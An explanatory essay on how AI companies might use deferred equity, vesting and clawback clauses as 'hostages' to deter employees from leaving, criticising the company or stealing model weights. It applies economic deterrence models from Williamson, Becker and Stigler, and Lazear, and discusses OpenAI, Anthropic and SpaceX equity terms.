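# Deferred equity and contractual hostages as tools for binding AI lab employees

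## What it means to hold an employee's pay as a hostage

Companies that build advanced AI systems rely on employees who could do serious damage with their knowledge and access. An engineer may be able to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), disable a safeguard, or take a method to a competitor. A state can imprison people for some of these acts. A private company can only dismiss people, sue them and stop paying them, and dismissal matters little to someone who was already leaving. But AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that take years to earn and can be hard to sell, so an employee may have a great deal of wealth that she does not yet fully control. Can a company bind the people who handle dangerous technology by putting that wealth at risk?

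Economists call an asset a hostage when one party stands to lose it by breaking a commitment, and that risk makes the commitment credible. The word recalls the old practice of rulers handing over relatives as security for a treaty. Here the hostage is property that the employee gives, and the company is usually the holder, meaning it has the power to take the property or release it.

### One engineer's shares

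Equity is an ownership stake in a company. Staff may receive it as shares, as options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) or as units that turn into shares later. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* uses the example of a grant of 20,000 shares over four years. An engineer with this grant owns none of the shares on the day it is made. The shares vest, meaning she earns them by staying, and her contract has a one-year cliff, a minimum period before any shares vest. If she resigns after eleven months, she leaves with none of them. At twelve months 5,000 shares vest at once, at two years she has 10,000, and at four years she has all 20,000.

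Suppose she resigns at two years. She keeps the 10,000 vested shares and loses the other 10,000. That loss is a forfeiture, which means losing pay or equity that has not yet vested or that the company has not yet paid. If the company also took back the 10,000 shares she had already earned, that would be a clawback. Both involve the same number of shares, worth the same amount that day. But the clawback is a much larger demand on her, because it takes back the reward for work she has done, while the forfeiture withholds a reward for work she will never do.

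Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no public market. SmartAsset notes that exercising options can bring a tax bill before the owner has any cash to pay it with. She has to wait for a stock-market listing, a private sale that the company permits, or a tender offer, which is an organised sale open to holders of a private company's shares. OpenAI, whose departure agreements brought this subject into public view in May 2024, had a tender offer in October 2025 in which more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years and could sell no more than $30 million worth, a cap that about 75 people reached. Whoever organises such a sale helps decide who can sell, how much and when,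 which gives them a hold on employees even after their shares have vested.

A stock market listing weakens the hold that deferred equity has on employees but doesn't end it. After most listings, staff can't sell their shares for three to six months, as 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) explains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that its employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after a later set of results. After that, most of them must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026) puts the paper gains of the company's option holders at $119 billion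 on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested through service. Employees who resign normally forfeit their share of the remaining $46 billion or so.

So far the engineer's shares depend only on her staying. A company can add other conditions by tying the equity to a document that she signs, and people often confuse the three usual documents. Suppose she believes that managers rushed a safety test. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep specified information confidential, may stop her from publishing the test results. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true or public information, so it would stop her from calling the managers careless in an interview based only on newspaper reports. If they had dismissed her over the quarrel, a release of claims, in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue the employer, would stop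 her from taking the dismissal to court. These documents make her shares a hostage only if the shares depend on her signing one or keeping to it.

### Why a promise needs support

The economist Oliver Williamson set out the theory behind all this in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and expanded it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He thought that judges could not enforce most long contracts cheaply and with full knowledge of the facts, because nobody can foresee everything that will go wrong and an outsider cannot see what the parties see. Lawyers and economists had tended to assume that judges could. One of his examples is a thirty-two-year coal supply agreement, which states that it will contain omissions. It requires the two companies to resolve any unfairness between themselves within sixty days, and to go to arbitration if they fail.

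The doubt applies with some force to an AI company. A court can award damages against an engineer who leaks model weights, but only after the leak, and she could not pay anything close to what the weights are worth.

Where courts are weak, the parties to a contract have to create their own safeguards, which Williamson called private ordering. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists hostages as one such safeguard, alongside audits, disclosure of information and special procedures for settling disputes, and a company has those other safeguards too.

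In his model, a supplier must pay for special equipment before anyone knows whether the buyer will still want the goods, and the buyer may cancel. In an example with illustrative numbers (not Williamson's), the equipment costs $10 and is useless for any other customer, and making the item costs a further $30. The item is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $100 to the buyer. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, and the buyer cancels half the time. If the buyer instead agrees to pay the supplier $10 whenever it cancels, the supplier breaks even at $40, and the buyer cancels only when the item is worth less than the $30 it costs to make. This promise raises the buyer's own expected gain from $12.50 to $14.50.

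In general, let v be the cost of making the item and k the cost of the equipment, and let the hostage be worth h to the buyer and αh to the supplier, where α lies between 0 and 1. With the top value of the item set at 1, the supplier breaks even at the price

p = v + (k − mαh) / (1 − m)

where m = p − h is the chance that the buyer cancels. The best outcome in the model needs h = k and α = 1: the hostage covers the supplier's loss exactly, and the supplier gets full value from it.

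An AI lab is in the supplier's position. It trains an engineer and gives her access to its systems before it knows how she will behave. If she can convince the lab that she will behave well, it can trust her with more and pay her more, so she may have her own reasons to let it hold her pay as a hostage.

### Screening and binding

A hostage can screen people before a deal and bind them after it. It screens them because those who expect to break their word are less willing to stake something on it, and it binds them because they lose something if they break the promise. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) applies both ideas to employment. An employer invests in a new recruit, who may use the job as a stepping stone. The recruit can sign a contract to repay the training costs on leaving early, or can buy a house near the office. Either one makes leaving more expensive. Only the repayment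 compensates the employer, but buying the house is evidence that the recruit plans to stay, since a person who expected an offer from another city would be slower to buy it.

In Raub's model, a hostage sends that signal of reliability only if posting it is less of a burden for a reliable person than for an unreliable one. If everyone posts the same hostage, the employer learns nothing about character, though the hostage may still bind. Standard equity grants look much more like the second case. The vesting cliff probably puts off people who plan to stay for six months, but a recruit who intends to steal something will sign the same grant agreement as everybody else.

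Raub also found that if an employee can lose the hostage without doing anything wrong, for example because she falls ill or the project fails, there is a value above which a sensible person will refuse to post it. A bigger hostage is therefore better only while honest people are confident of getting it back.

### The holder's temptation

The company might cheat as well as the engineer. Williamson saw that the holder of a hostage may want to keep it, and may stage a breach or use a technicality to do so. The holder may also exploit the gaps that every contract has. A company could treat fair criticism as a breach of confidence, or dismiss someone a week before a large block of shares vests.

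His remedy is to choose a hostage that the giver values and the holder does not. He wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and the holder has less reason to keep her. Raub's house near the office fits well, since the employer gains nothing when the employee has to sell it.

A hostage that is worthless to its holder works for screening and is safest against a greedy holder, but, as Williamson made clear, it does not compensate the holder for losses. In the model above, α = 1 was best because the supplier had real losses to cover. In an AI company, it is hard to see how compensation could matter for the gravest acts, because ten thousand shares would not repair the theft of a frontier model. The hostage is there to prevent such acts, so the company has little reason to choose one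 it would gain from keeping.

Equity is not an ideal hostage by this test, because when an employee forfeits shares, the other owners are left with a slightly larger part of the company. In a large firm, the gain from any single engineer is small, perhaps too small to tempt anyone. But managers may still be tempted to threaten her with forfeiture, because her silence may be worth far more to them than her shares.

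A blunter objection from game theory is that the holder only promises to return the hostage, and will keep that promise only if it benefits from doing so at the time. An employer does have a reason to keep its promise, since breaking it could put off future hires who hear about it. That reason is weaker if employees who lose their shares must also keep quiet about how it happened.

### Offered at the start or imposed at the end

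Williamson used franchises to answer critics, who often say that the stronger side simply dictates such arrangements. In a franchise, independent owners run outlets under a shared brand and must make investments that they lose if the brand's founder ends the contract. Williamson imagined that the owners had instead bought their territories outright, then discovered that travelling customers judge the whole chain by its worst outlet, so that each owner can save money by lowering quality at the others' expense. The owners themselves would then hire the founder to inspect them and would ask each other for hostages, so the terms would be the same whoever proposed them. He argued that what matters is that both sides know the terms at the outset and set the price accordingly.

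This is a good defence of a condition that the engineer reads before she takes the job. She can ask for more money, or go to another laboratory. (In practice she may not read it, and the other laboratories may have the same one.)

A condition that first appears when an employee resigns was not part of the bargain she accepted when she was hired. By then she has worked for two years at a price that treated the vested shares as hers. The company is no longer deciding whether to hire her, so the condition cannot help it screen candidates, and she gets nothing in return for the new promise. Williamson used "commitment" for acts that support an exchange and "threat" for one-sided moves to gain an advantage. A demand that she sign or lose earned shares is much closer to a threat. If the company pays for the new promise, for instance with severance money, it is offering a new bargain that she can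 refuse without losing anything she has earned.

Some agreements fall in between. A grant may let the company set further conditions later. The employee formally accepted that on her first day, but she could not weigh conditions she had not seen.

### What the company wants to prevent

Companies may want a hostage against three kinds of conduct: leaving for a rival, speaking against the company, and misusing access.

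Ordinary vesting already discourages people from leaving. Andrew Benson, the chief executive of Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that Anthropic's staff turnover had been very low and that the rising value of its shares had deterred people from going, according to 24 Chasa. Benson makes his living from such shares, and low turnover can have other causes, but the incentive to stay is clear. It is also crude, because an engineer who retires forfeits exactly as much as one who joins a competitor. To treat the two differently, a company needs a narrower trigger (the act or finding that allows the holder to take the hostage).

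Using pay to restrict speech is a problem because other people have an interest in what employees say. Raub retells an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure him by confessing to something shameful, which the kidnapper can reveal if the prisoner talks. Both of them are better off, but the police never hear of the crime. Williamson conceded in a footnote that an alliance between two parties can harm a third. A company and a well-paid former employee might both be content with a non-disparagement clause that keeps a warning from the public.

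A rogue insider is someone who uses legitimate access to steal, sabotage or seize control of an AI system. The public and the company both want to prevent this, so holding pay hostage is much easier to justify here than it is for speech. The practical difficulty is detection. Resignations and interviews are public, but a careful thief hides the theft, and the company cannot cancel an employee's equity over an act it never discovers. Any estimate of whether the threatened loss outweighs the thief's gain must therefore include the chance of escape. A clause triggered by "conduct harmful to the company" would also cover critics and engineers who change jobs, and would let the company decide which of them it applies to.

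## Working out which acts a forfeiture can deter

Economists' standard way of estimating which acts a forfeiture can deter comes from work on police corruption. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how a government could keep police and auditors honest when it catches only some of those who take bribes. They proposed giving each officer something to lose, and making it larger where the chance of catching her is smaller.

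### Becker and Stigler's bond

Take an officer who earns $80,000 and could earn $50,000 in another job. Someone offers her a $10,000 bribe. There is a one-in-four chance that her superiors find out, and then she loses both the bribe and the job. If she stays honest she has $80,000. If she takes the bribe she has a 75% chance of $90,000 and a 25% chance of $50,000, which also averages $80,000. So $30,000 above her outside wage is just enough to keep her honest. Ben Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017), from a course at MIT, gives the general form:

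extra pay = bribe × (1 − p) / p

where p is the chance that her superiors catch her.

Paying every officer that much is expensive. Becker and Stigler suggested that the government charge each recruit an entry fee that offsets the extra pay. An honest officer earns the fee back over time and ends up with the market wage, while a corrupt one risks losing the fee. The fee is a bond, or a hostage in the form of money. AI companies charge recruits no entry fee, but an engineer who accepts shares later instead of cash now builds up a similar stake.

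In the bribery example the officer loses the bribe if her superiors catch her. Many wrongdoers keep what they gained, and then the condition is simpler. Let H be the wealth at stake, p the chance that the company detects the act, attributes it to her and punishes it by forfeiture, and G her private gain. The threat deters her when

p × H ≥ G

or, put the other way, when H is at least G / p. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, use this version for workers who slack off, since an employer can't take back an afternoon of rest. The basic thought is older than any of this. Jeremy Bentham argued in *The Rationale of Reward* that an official tempted by corruption would have to set the profit against his salary and his future pension as well.

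All three variables are easy to misjudge. For example, p is about 0.3 if a company has a 70% chance of noticing a theft, a 65% chance of tracing it to the right person once it has noticed, and a 65% chance of then proving enough to cancel her shares. Olken's experiment in Indonesian villages shows how much the last stage matters. He raised the chance of a government audit of road projects from 4% to 100%, and the share of spending that was missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of it was bad paperwork, which does not prove theft.

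G is the thief's gain, which can be far smaller than the victim's loss. Friedman (1981) gives the example of a burglar who takes $10,000 worth of goods but clears only $3,000 after paying the fence and his other costs. An expected punishment of just over $3,000 would deter him. Model weights might be worth billions to the laboratory that trained them, but an employee deciding whether to copy them will compare the forfeiture with what a buyer would pay her.

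H is what the employee loses compared with her next-best position. An engineer who forfeits 10,000 unvested shares but joins another lab that grants her just as many has lost very little, whatever the shares were worth on paper. Akerlof and Katz add that deferred pay deters little at the start of a career, because the stake, which they call a trust fund, takes time to build. One solution they mention is to put recent hires in jobs that are easy to monitor and move them to more responsible ones later. An AI company could similarly delay new hires' access to model weights.

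### Prison and conscience

Forfeiture is seldom the only thing on an employee's mind. She may also face prison, and she may think the act is wrong, or that it is her duty. With these included, the threat deters her when

pH + qJ ≥ G + V

Here q is the chance of prison or some other outside penalty, and J is the sum she would pay to avoid that penalty. V is the moral value she puts on acting, measured as the most she would give up to do it. V is positive for someone who believes the public must hear a warning and negative for someone who would feel ashamed of stealing, possibly so negative that no buyer could tempt her. Raub mentions these "internal sanctions" as one reason some people keep their word without a hostage.

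The inequality measures conscience in money, which is crude. But it still shows that the forfeiture changes the decisions only of people who would otherwise have acted and whose net advantage from acting is no more than pH.

### A critic, a seller of secrets and a usurper

The figures in these three cases are illustrative, though the critic's $2 million is roughly what Daniel Kokotajlo had at stake when he left OpenAI in 2024.

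The critic is a former employee who wants to say publicly, under her own name, that her old company is careless about safety. If she does, the company can take her $2 million in shares. The company will certainly hear of it and there is little doubt about who said it, so p is 0.95 and her expected loss is $1.9 million. She gains no money by speaking, so she will do it only if telling the public is worth more than $1.9 million to her.

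The seller has been offered $20 million for secret technical methods. He hides what he does, and the chance that the company traces it to him and takes his shares is 0.3. If he can keep the money even when he is caught, H has to be $20 million divided by 0.3, or about $67 million. If the authorities would recover the payment when they caught him, Becker and Stigler's version applies and H drops to about $47 million. Both sums are far above the critic's $2 million.

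The usurper wants to take control of the company's most powerful system, or of the company through it. This case has a different structure, because someone who succeeds may control the people who would have punished him. He loses the hostage only if he fails. Let s be his chance of success and Z the value of the prize to him. The threat deters him when

(1 − s) × H ≥ s × Z

If an attempt has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth $1 billion, H must be about $111 million to deter it. The required H rises to $1 billion at a 50% chance and $9 billion at 90%. This optimistically assumes that the company identifies and punishes every failed attempt. If it traced only half of them, H would have to be about $222 million in the 10% case.

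The required hostage therefore grows fastest for the most dangerous plots, those most likely to succeed. Deterring a plot with a 1% chance of success takes a hostage of about $10 million, which some senior staff do have at stake, but no pay package is large enough to deter a plot that will probably succeed.

### Why the same clause falls harder on the critic

Suppose the company holds $2 million of each person's shares under one broad clause. If the critic's speech is lawful and she faces no other penalty, the clause raises her expected loss from nothing to $1.9 million. The seller already risks prison. If he would pay $30 million to avoid the sentence, and his chance of receiving it is also 0.3, his expected penalty is $9 million without the clause and $9.6 million with it. Both are less than the $20 million he is offered, so he sells in either case.

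A larger hostage doesn't fix this. The seller would refuse only with about $37 million at stake if the prison term is counted, or $67 million if it isn't. At $67 million, the critic would face an expected loss of more than $63 million. If the same trigger also covers speech, an H large enough to deter the seller is far more than enough to silence nearly every critic.

Public pensions give a real comparison, since many American officials lose theirs on conviction for corruption, in addition to going to prison. Courts and legislators have defended this as a deterrent. Jacobs, Friel and O'Callaghan (1997), in *Pension Forfeiture*, were not persuaded, and replied that the same argument would justify any punishment whatever. They would rather rely on prison and fines. I think their objection is strongest

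 where the loss has nothing to do with the offence. A building inspector who takes a single $100 bribe after twenty-five years forfeits far more than a newcomer who takes a fortune. Equity has the same defect, because H depends on when an engineer joined and what the shares have done since. Two people with identical access to the weights may have $30 million and almost nothing at stake.

The closest public-sector equivalent to a clause against rogue insiders is the Hiss Act, which Congress passed in 1954 and narrowed in 1961 to national-security offences such as treason, espionage and disclosing classified information. A federal employee loses her pension if she is convicted of one of these offences or refuses to testify in proceedings about her loyalty or an immediate threat to national security. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, a convicted employee's spouse can still receive a spousal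 pension if the spouse cooperates fully with the investigation. This exception softens the penalty, but it also raises p by giving someone who may know about the crime a reason to report it.

### Changing the numbers

The table shows how large a hostage, in millions of dollars, would deter a seller who keeps his gain and faces no other penalty.

| Private gain | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
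|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| $5 million | 50 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| $20 million | 200 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 22.2 |

A $2 million stake is enough to deter the act in two of the twelve cases. A $30 million stake, the most anyone could sell in OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, is enough in eight.

Doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the hostage that the company needs. Better access logs and tighter controls on copying can raise p that much for theft without affecting the critic, whose actions the company could already see. So a company that wants to stop thieves without frightening critics does better to spend money on detection than to increase the threat.

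In the simplest economic theory, the company would instead watch almost nobody and demand an enormous bond from everyone, because detection costs money and threats are free. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why real firms don't do this. American businesses were then spending about $12 billion a year on security, much of it to control crime by their own staff. Part of the explanation is that courts dislike penalty clauses and people fear that a firm will invent an offence to keep the bond. But Dickens and colleagues suspected that fairness mattered most, because managers hesitate to impose a punishment that looks out of proportion and honest workers resent an employer who treats them as likely thieves.

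Some evidence suggests that the deterrent effects of pay at stake and monitoring depend on each other. Olken's lecture covers a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of a 1996 crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals. The prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% in the first nine months. Procurement officers' pay made a statistically clear difference only afterwards, when monitoring had eased but not stopped. An officer who earned 10% more relative to her outside options then paid prices roughly 2.5% lower. This fits the theory that a good salary deters nobody if there is no chance of losing it, and adds little when monitoring is intense. However, this is a single study of hospitals in one city, and the sums involved were far smaller than $20 million.

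A company that takes shares on weak evidence makes its threat less effective, because employees who behave well may lose their shares anyway. If an innocent employee's chance of losing her shares is f, the condition becomes (p − f) × H ≥ G. With f at 0.1, the $67 million needed to deter the seller rises to $100 million.

As for moral value, a critic who would give up $500,000 to issue her warning stays silent under the $2 million clause, while one who would give up $3 million speaks. They differ in how strongly they feel and probably in how rich they are, since $1.9 million means less to someone with $50 million elsewhere. Neither difference has much to do with whether the warning is true. The seller's modest dislike of betraying colleagues may protect the company more than his shares do. If overcoming his scruples would take $15 million, and prison counts for $9 million as before, he turns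 the offer down even without a hostage.

### Open moves and small breaches

Forfeiture should work well when the company can see the act and the gain is modest. The clearest example is leaving for a rival. The company will soon learn who the new employer is, so p is close to 1, and the gain is the difference between the two pay packages. An engineer who would forfeit $2 million by leaving will normally turn down an offer worth $1 million more than her current pay. But the rival can offer to replace what she would lose, in which case the hostage only raises the price of hiring her.

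Forfeiture can also deter small breaches that leave a trace, such as copying files to a personal laptop to save an evening's work or lending a colleague a login. If the benefit to the employee is worth, say, $500 and she has a 50% chance of being caught through the logs, a forfeiture of about $1,000 is enough, and the company doesn't need to threaten her whole grant.

A lab also has a good reason not to take all of an employee's shares for a minor breach. An old objection to extreme penalties, which Dickens and colleagues trace to Stigler, is that a thief who would hang for stealing $10 might as well steal $10,000. Similarly, an employee who has already forfeited all their shares over a careless download has none left to lose when someone offers to buy the files. Dickens and colleagues note that a firm can avoid this by taking a larger fraction of the bond for a more serious offence.

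### Experiments with hostages

All of this assumes that people respond to a hostage roughly as the arithmetic implies. Werner Raub and Gideon Keren examined this assumption in *Hostages as a commitment device* (1993), where they set out a game-theoretic model and tested it on several scenarios. Their companion paper, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. They derived the conditions under which a hostage should produce cooperation, then ran several experiments to see how well the theory described what people did.

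In an illustrative game, two players get $30 each if both cooperate and $10 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $50 and the other gets nothing. Before playing, each can hand over a hostage that she loses if she defects. If both hand over hostages worth more than $20, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. This is the deterrence condition with p equal to 1 and G equal to $20.

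On that reasoning, it shouldn't matter where a lost hostage goes. But Raub later surveyed the experimental evidence, including his work with Keren and other researchers' studies of trust, and reported that trust and cooperation depended strongly on whether the hostage compensated the injured party. People seem to care about what they will receive if the other side cheats, as well as the other side's reasons not to cheat.

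This is awkward for AI companies because forfeited shares cannot make up for a stolen model. The experiments also apply better to employees who criticize the company or change jobs than to those who steal from it, because a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can work out from her own payoff whether the other player betrayed her, and a company cannot count on detecting theft that way.

### People who don't fit the arithmetic

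Some of the people a company should worry about most are not acting for money. One may be working for a foreign government out of conviction, and another because someone has threatened his family. For them G is hard to express in dollars, and raising H from $2 million to $20 million might not deter them. An employee who believes the company is heading for a disaster may also put little value on its shares, since the disaster would make them worthless.

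A threat can even provoke the conduct it is meant to prevent. Dickens and colleagues cite work on criminal punishment suggesting that people who think a penalty unjust may become bitter enough to offend more. Similarly, an engineer who had not wanted to criticise her employer might want to after reading the forfeiture clause. In such cases, a larger H increases V in the inequality.

A person's tenth million dollars also matters less to them than their first, so losing $2 million hurts a family more if it is most of their savings. A hostage is therefore more powerful against ordinary employees with most of their wealth in one company, including critics, and weaker against people who are already rich.

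A critic can avoid most of the expected loss by staying anonymous. If she gives her story to a journalist who protects her name, p might fall from 0.95 to 0.05, and her expected loss from $1.9 million to $100,000. Olken found a similar adjustment in Indonesia, where auditors checked the accounts and construction sites of road projects but not who had been hired. In the audited villages, relatives of the project head became about 14 percentage points more likely, compared with other villagers, to get paid work on the road. If a company punishes named criticism, some of it will probably continue anonymously, which makes it harder for outsiders to check and for the company to answer.

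## Choosing what to hold: unvested shares, vested shares, deferred cash or the right to sell

The deterrence condition treats H as a single sum of money, but $2 million in unvested shares and $2 million in severance pay bind an employee at different times, and she escapes them in different ways. A company has five realistic options for what to hold.

| Hostage | What the employee loses | What the company gains by taking it | How long the hold lasts | How she escapes |
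|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Shares she expected to earn | Shares it can grant to someone else | Until each block vests or she leaves | A rival replaces the grant |
| Vested equity | Pay for work she has done | The full value of the shares | Until she sells or the company's right expires | She sells in a tender offer or after a listing |
| Deferred cash | A fixed sum | The same sum | Until the payment date, which can fall after she leaves | A rival pays her the sum |
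| Access to tender offers | A chance to sell, though not the shares | Usually very little | Until the company lists | She waits for the listing |
| Severance pay | Money offered when she leaves | The same sum | Until the last instalment | She turns the offer down |

Unvested equity is the easiest of these to defend. Its weakness is that an engineer forfeits all of it when she resigns, so it can't influence what she does afterward, including what she tells newspapers.

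Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had been there for four months, and employees must wait six months before any of their stock vests, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, so he left with none. He then wrote publicly that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Mint reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. He would have lost the same shares by leaving quietly, so the forfeiture gave him a reason to stay but no reason to keep quiet once he left. Anthropic then had no equity of his left to threaten, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

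By contrast, an employee keeps vested equity when she leaves, so a company with the power to cancel it can put pressure on her for years afterwards. It may also be most of what long-serving staff own. Both facts make it well suited to silencing former employees.

Deferred cash is a promise to pay a fixed sum later. It is usually a retention bonus, such as $1 million if the employee is still there in two years. But it can also be paid after she leaves. A company could hold back $1 million of an engineer's pay until two years after her departure and cancel it only if she turned out to have stolen files. The sum doesn't depend on the share price, so both sides know how much is at stake, and an employee who warns the public about the company doesn't reduce the value of her deferred pay. However, the company has to find the cash, the employee misses out on any growth in the shares, and she may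 never be paid if the company fails.

An employee banned from tender offers keeps her shares but loses a chance to sell them. The cost to her depends on how long she expects to wait for another chance to sell and how much risk she can tolerate. If she would accept as little as $1.5 million today for shares priced at $2 million, missing the sale costs her about $500,000. It could cost her much more if she had no idea when the next sale would be.

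Severance pay comes too late to influence how anyone behaves at work, and will usually be small next to an AI researcher's equity.

### Lazear's delayed pay

The economist Edward Lazear gave the standard account of deferred pay in 1979, when he set out to explain why firms forced people to retire at a fixed age. He argued that firms pay workers less than they produce early in their careers and more later. The risk of losing the well-paid years deters workers from shirking or stealing. But workers who earn more than they produce would want to stay too long, so the contract needs an end date.

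Suppose an engineer produces $1 million of work a year for four years and could earn $1 million a year elsewhere. Her company pays her $600,000 in the first year, $800,000 in the second, $1.2 million in the third and $1.4 million in the fourth. Ignoring interest, her total pay equals the $4 million of work she produces. Her stake at any point is the value of the work she has produced minus what she has been paid, which she can recover only by staying. It is $400,000 after one year, $600,000 after two, $400,000 after three and nothing after four.

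That last figure is a problem for a company worried about what people take with them when they leave. A pension that the company can withhold would solve it, as would any other payment due after the employee leaves.

The company stands to gain exactly as much by cheating as the engineer has at stake. After two years it owes her $2.6 million for work that will be worth $2 million, so it would save $600,000 by finding an excuse to dismiss her. Deferring more of her pay would deter her more strongly, but it would increase the company's gain from defaulting by the same amount. Concern for its reputation with recruits deters the company less if it has stopped hiring or expects a new owner.

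Paying in shares makes it hard to predict how much an engineer would lose if she were dismissed and how much the company would gain. If a company grants her 20,000 shares at $50 each and the price rises to $250, the 10,000 shares still unvested after two years are worth $2.5 million, five times what either side planned. She then has a much stronger reason to behave. But the company could also dismiss her, keep the 10,000 unvested shares, and use only 4,000 of them to offer her replacement a new $1 million grant.

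Lazear's theory predicts that firms will defer less pay in jobs that are easy to monitor. Hutchens (1987) tested this prediction with American survey data in *A Test of Lazear's Theory of Delayed Payment Contracts*. AI research is hard to monitor and AI companies defer a lot of pay, but a start-up that only wanted to save cash would do the same. The evidence on retirement is mixed. In *A Test of Lazear's Mandatory Retirement Model*, Stern and Todd note that pensions and mandatory retirement tend to go together, which fits the theory, but their estimates of how older men retired contradicted one of its important implications.

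In later work Lazear argued that pensions are partly a form of severance pay, because many firms pay workers to leave by offering a more valuable pension to those who retire early. A lab might also need to pay some employees to leave. An engineer who has lost faith in the company but has $5 million left to vest has a strong reason to stay and keep all her access, even when everyone would be better off if she left. A larger block of unvested equity makes this problem worse.

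### Who gains from a cancelled share

If a company cancels one engineer's $2 million stake, someone who owns 1% of the company gains only about $20,000. But a clause that allows this applies to everyone who signs it. If the company cancelled the $2 million stakes of 500 former employees, the same owner would gain about $10 million, so founders and investors who sit on the board would have a personal financial interest in the decision.

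Companies also save on new grants when employees forfeit shares. SpaceX's *Amended & Restated 2015 Equity Incentive Plan* returns forfeited unvested shares to the reserve for future awards, so the company can grant one person's forfeited shares to the next recruit. This common arrangement is harmless if resignation triggers the forfeiture, because the employee controls that decision, but it is more worrying if the forfeiture depends on a manager's opinion of her conduct.

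Access to tender offers comes closer to Williamson's ideal of a hostage that the giver values and the holder does not. If outside investors are buying, the company gains no money by excluding one seller, because the investors will buy from somebody else. It therefore has little financial reason to exclude anyone. But the threat of exclusion also costs the company nothing, which may make it very attractive to managers who want a former employee to keep quiet. People leaving OpenAI faced this threat in 2024.

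### SpaceX's power over former employees

SpaceX became an AI company when it bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, on 2 February 2026 (*SpaceX Files Its S-1*, 2026). Its equity terms were already well known to be severe. In March 2024 TechCrunch described internal documents that let SpaceX buy back former employees' vested shares within six months of their departure, and pay nothing if it had fired them for cause. The company could also ban current and former employees from tender offers for "an act of dishonesty against the company" or for breaking its written policies. One former employee said that people often didn't know about the dishonesty condition when they signed up.

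SpaceX published the 2015 plan and its standard option agreement when it prepared to list, and both documents confirm the buyback terms. The company may buy vested shares within six months of any departure at fair market value, as set by its board. After a dismissal for cause, the price is $0, which makes the purchase a clawback. "Cause" includes serious crimes and fraud, but also disclosing confidential information without permission and intentionally and materially breaching any contract with the company. SpaceX decides at its sole discretion whether a dismissal was for cause.

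The plan and the option agreement contradict each other about the price. The plan sets it at fair market value for all vested shares and prevails in a conflict, so a dismissed engineer could argue that SpaceX owed her that amount. However, the plan also lets the board correct inconsistencies and makes its good-faith decisions final.

Someone forced to sell shares at a fair price can still lose a lot if their value later rises. SpaceX was worth about $180 billion in December 2023, according to TechCrunch. The Daily Beast's *SpaceX Warns Investors About Major Elon Musk ‘Risk Factor’* reports that its 2025 tender offer valued it at $400 billion. Anyone who had to sell in early 2024 missed that increase.

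The evidence for the ban from tender offers is TechCrunch's reporting, as the option agreement doesn't mention it. Such a ban would hurt because the company's own sales, normally held twice a year, were the only way most people could get cash for their shares. Under the agreement, staff could not sell without the board's consent, and an employee who tried could forfeit her shares. SpaceX stated that it didn't intend to allow sales to foreigners, competitors or anyone it considered unfriendly, or sales through brokers or trading websites.

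Even after they vest, options are less secure than shares. Employees who leave SpaceX normally have 60 days to exercise their vested options, and those dismissed for cause lose them immediately. While SpaceX was private, employees who exercised their options had to pay for shares that the company might not let them sell. A former employee told TechCrunch that the terms kept people under the company's control after they left. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, said it was unusual to make participation in a tender offer depend on conduct, or for a typical start-up to be able to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong.

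These terms do not cover everyone. SpaceX stopped making awards under the 2015 plan in December 2024, when it adopted its *2024 Equity Incentive Plan*. Older awards, which then covered about 45 million shares, kept their original terms.

### When longer deferral backfires

Banking regulators have more experience than AI companies of using deferred pay to control employees who could do serious harm. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, British rules made banks defer variable pay for three to seven years and allowed it to be clawed back for seven to ten years in cases of severe underperformance. The rules covered 1,746 people at Barclays alone. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) models whether rules like these make banks safer and concludes that they often don't.

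In their argument, shareholders set bankers' pay. Shareholders who expect the government to rescue a failing bank want more risk than is good for the public, and they pay their bankers to take it. A deferral rule doesn't change what the shareholders want, and they can respond by adjusting salaries or the size of bonuses. The rule raises the cost of incentive pay, as a tax would. It reduces risk only if it makes rewarding recklessness more expensive relative to rewarding caution.

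In the model, very long deferral always backfires, and moderate deferral reliably reduces risk only when bankers have lucrative offers elsewhere. Those offers probably force the bank to make up for the delay with a larger deferred sum, which gives the banker more to lose if the bank fails. When bankers have poor alternatives, the effect of moderate deferral depends on how the results of bad risks come to light over time.

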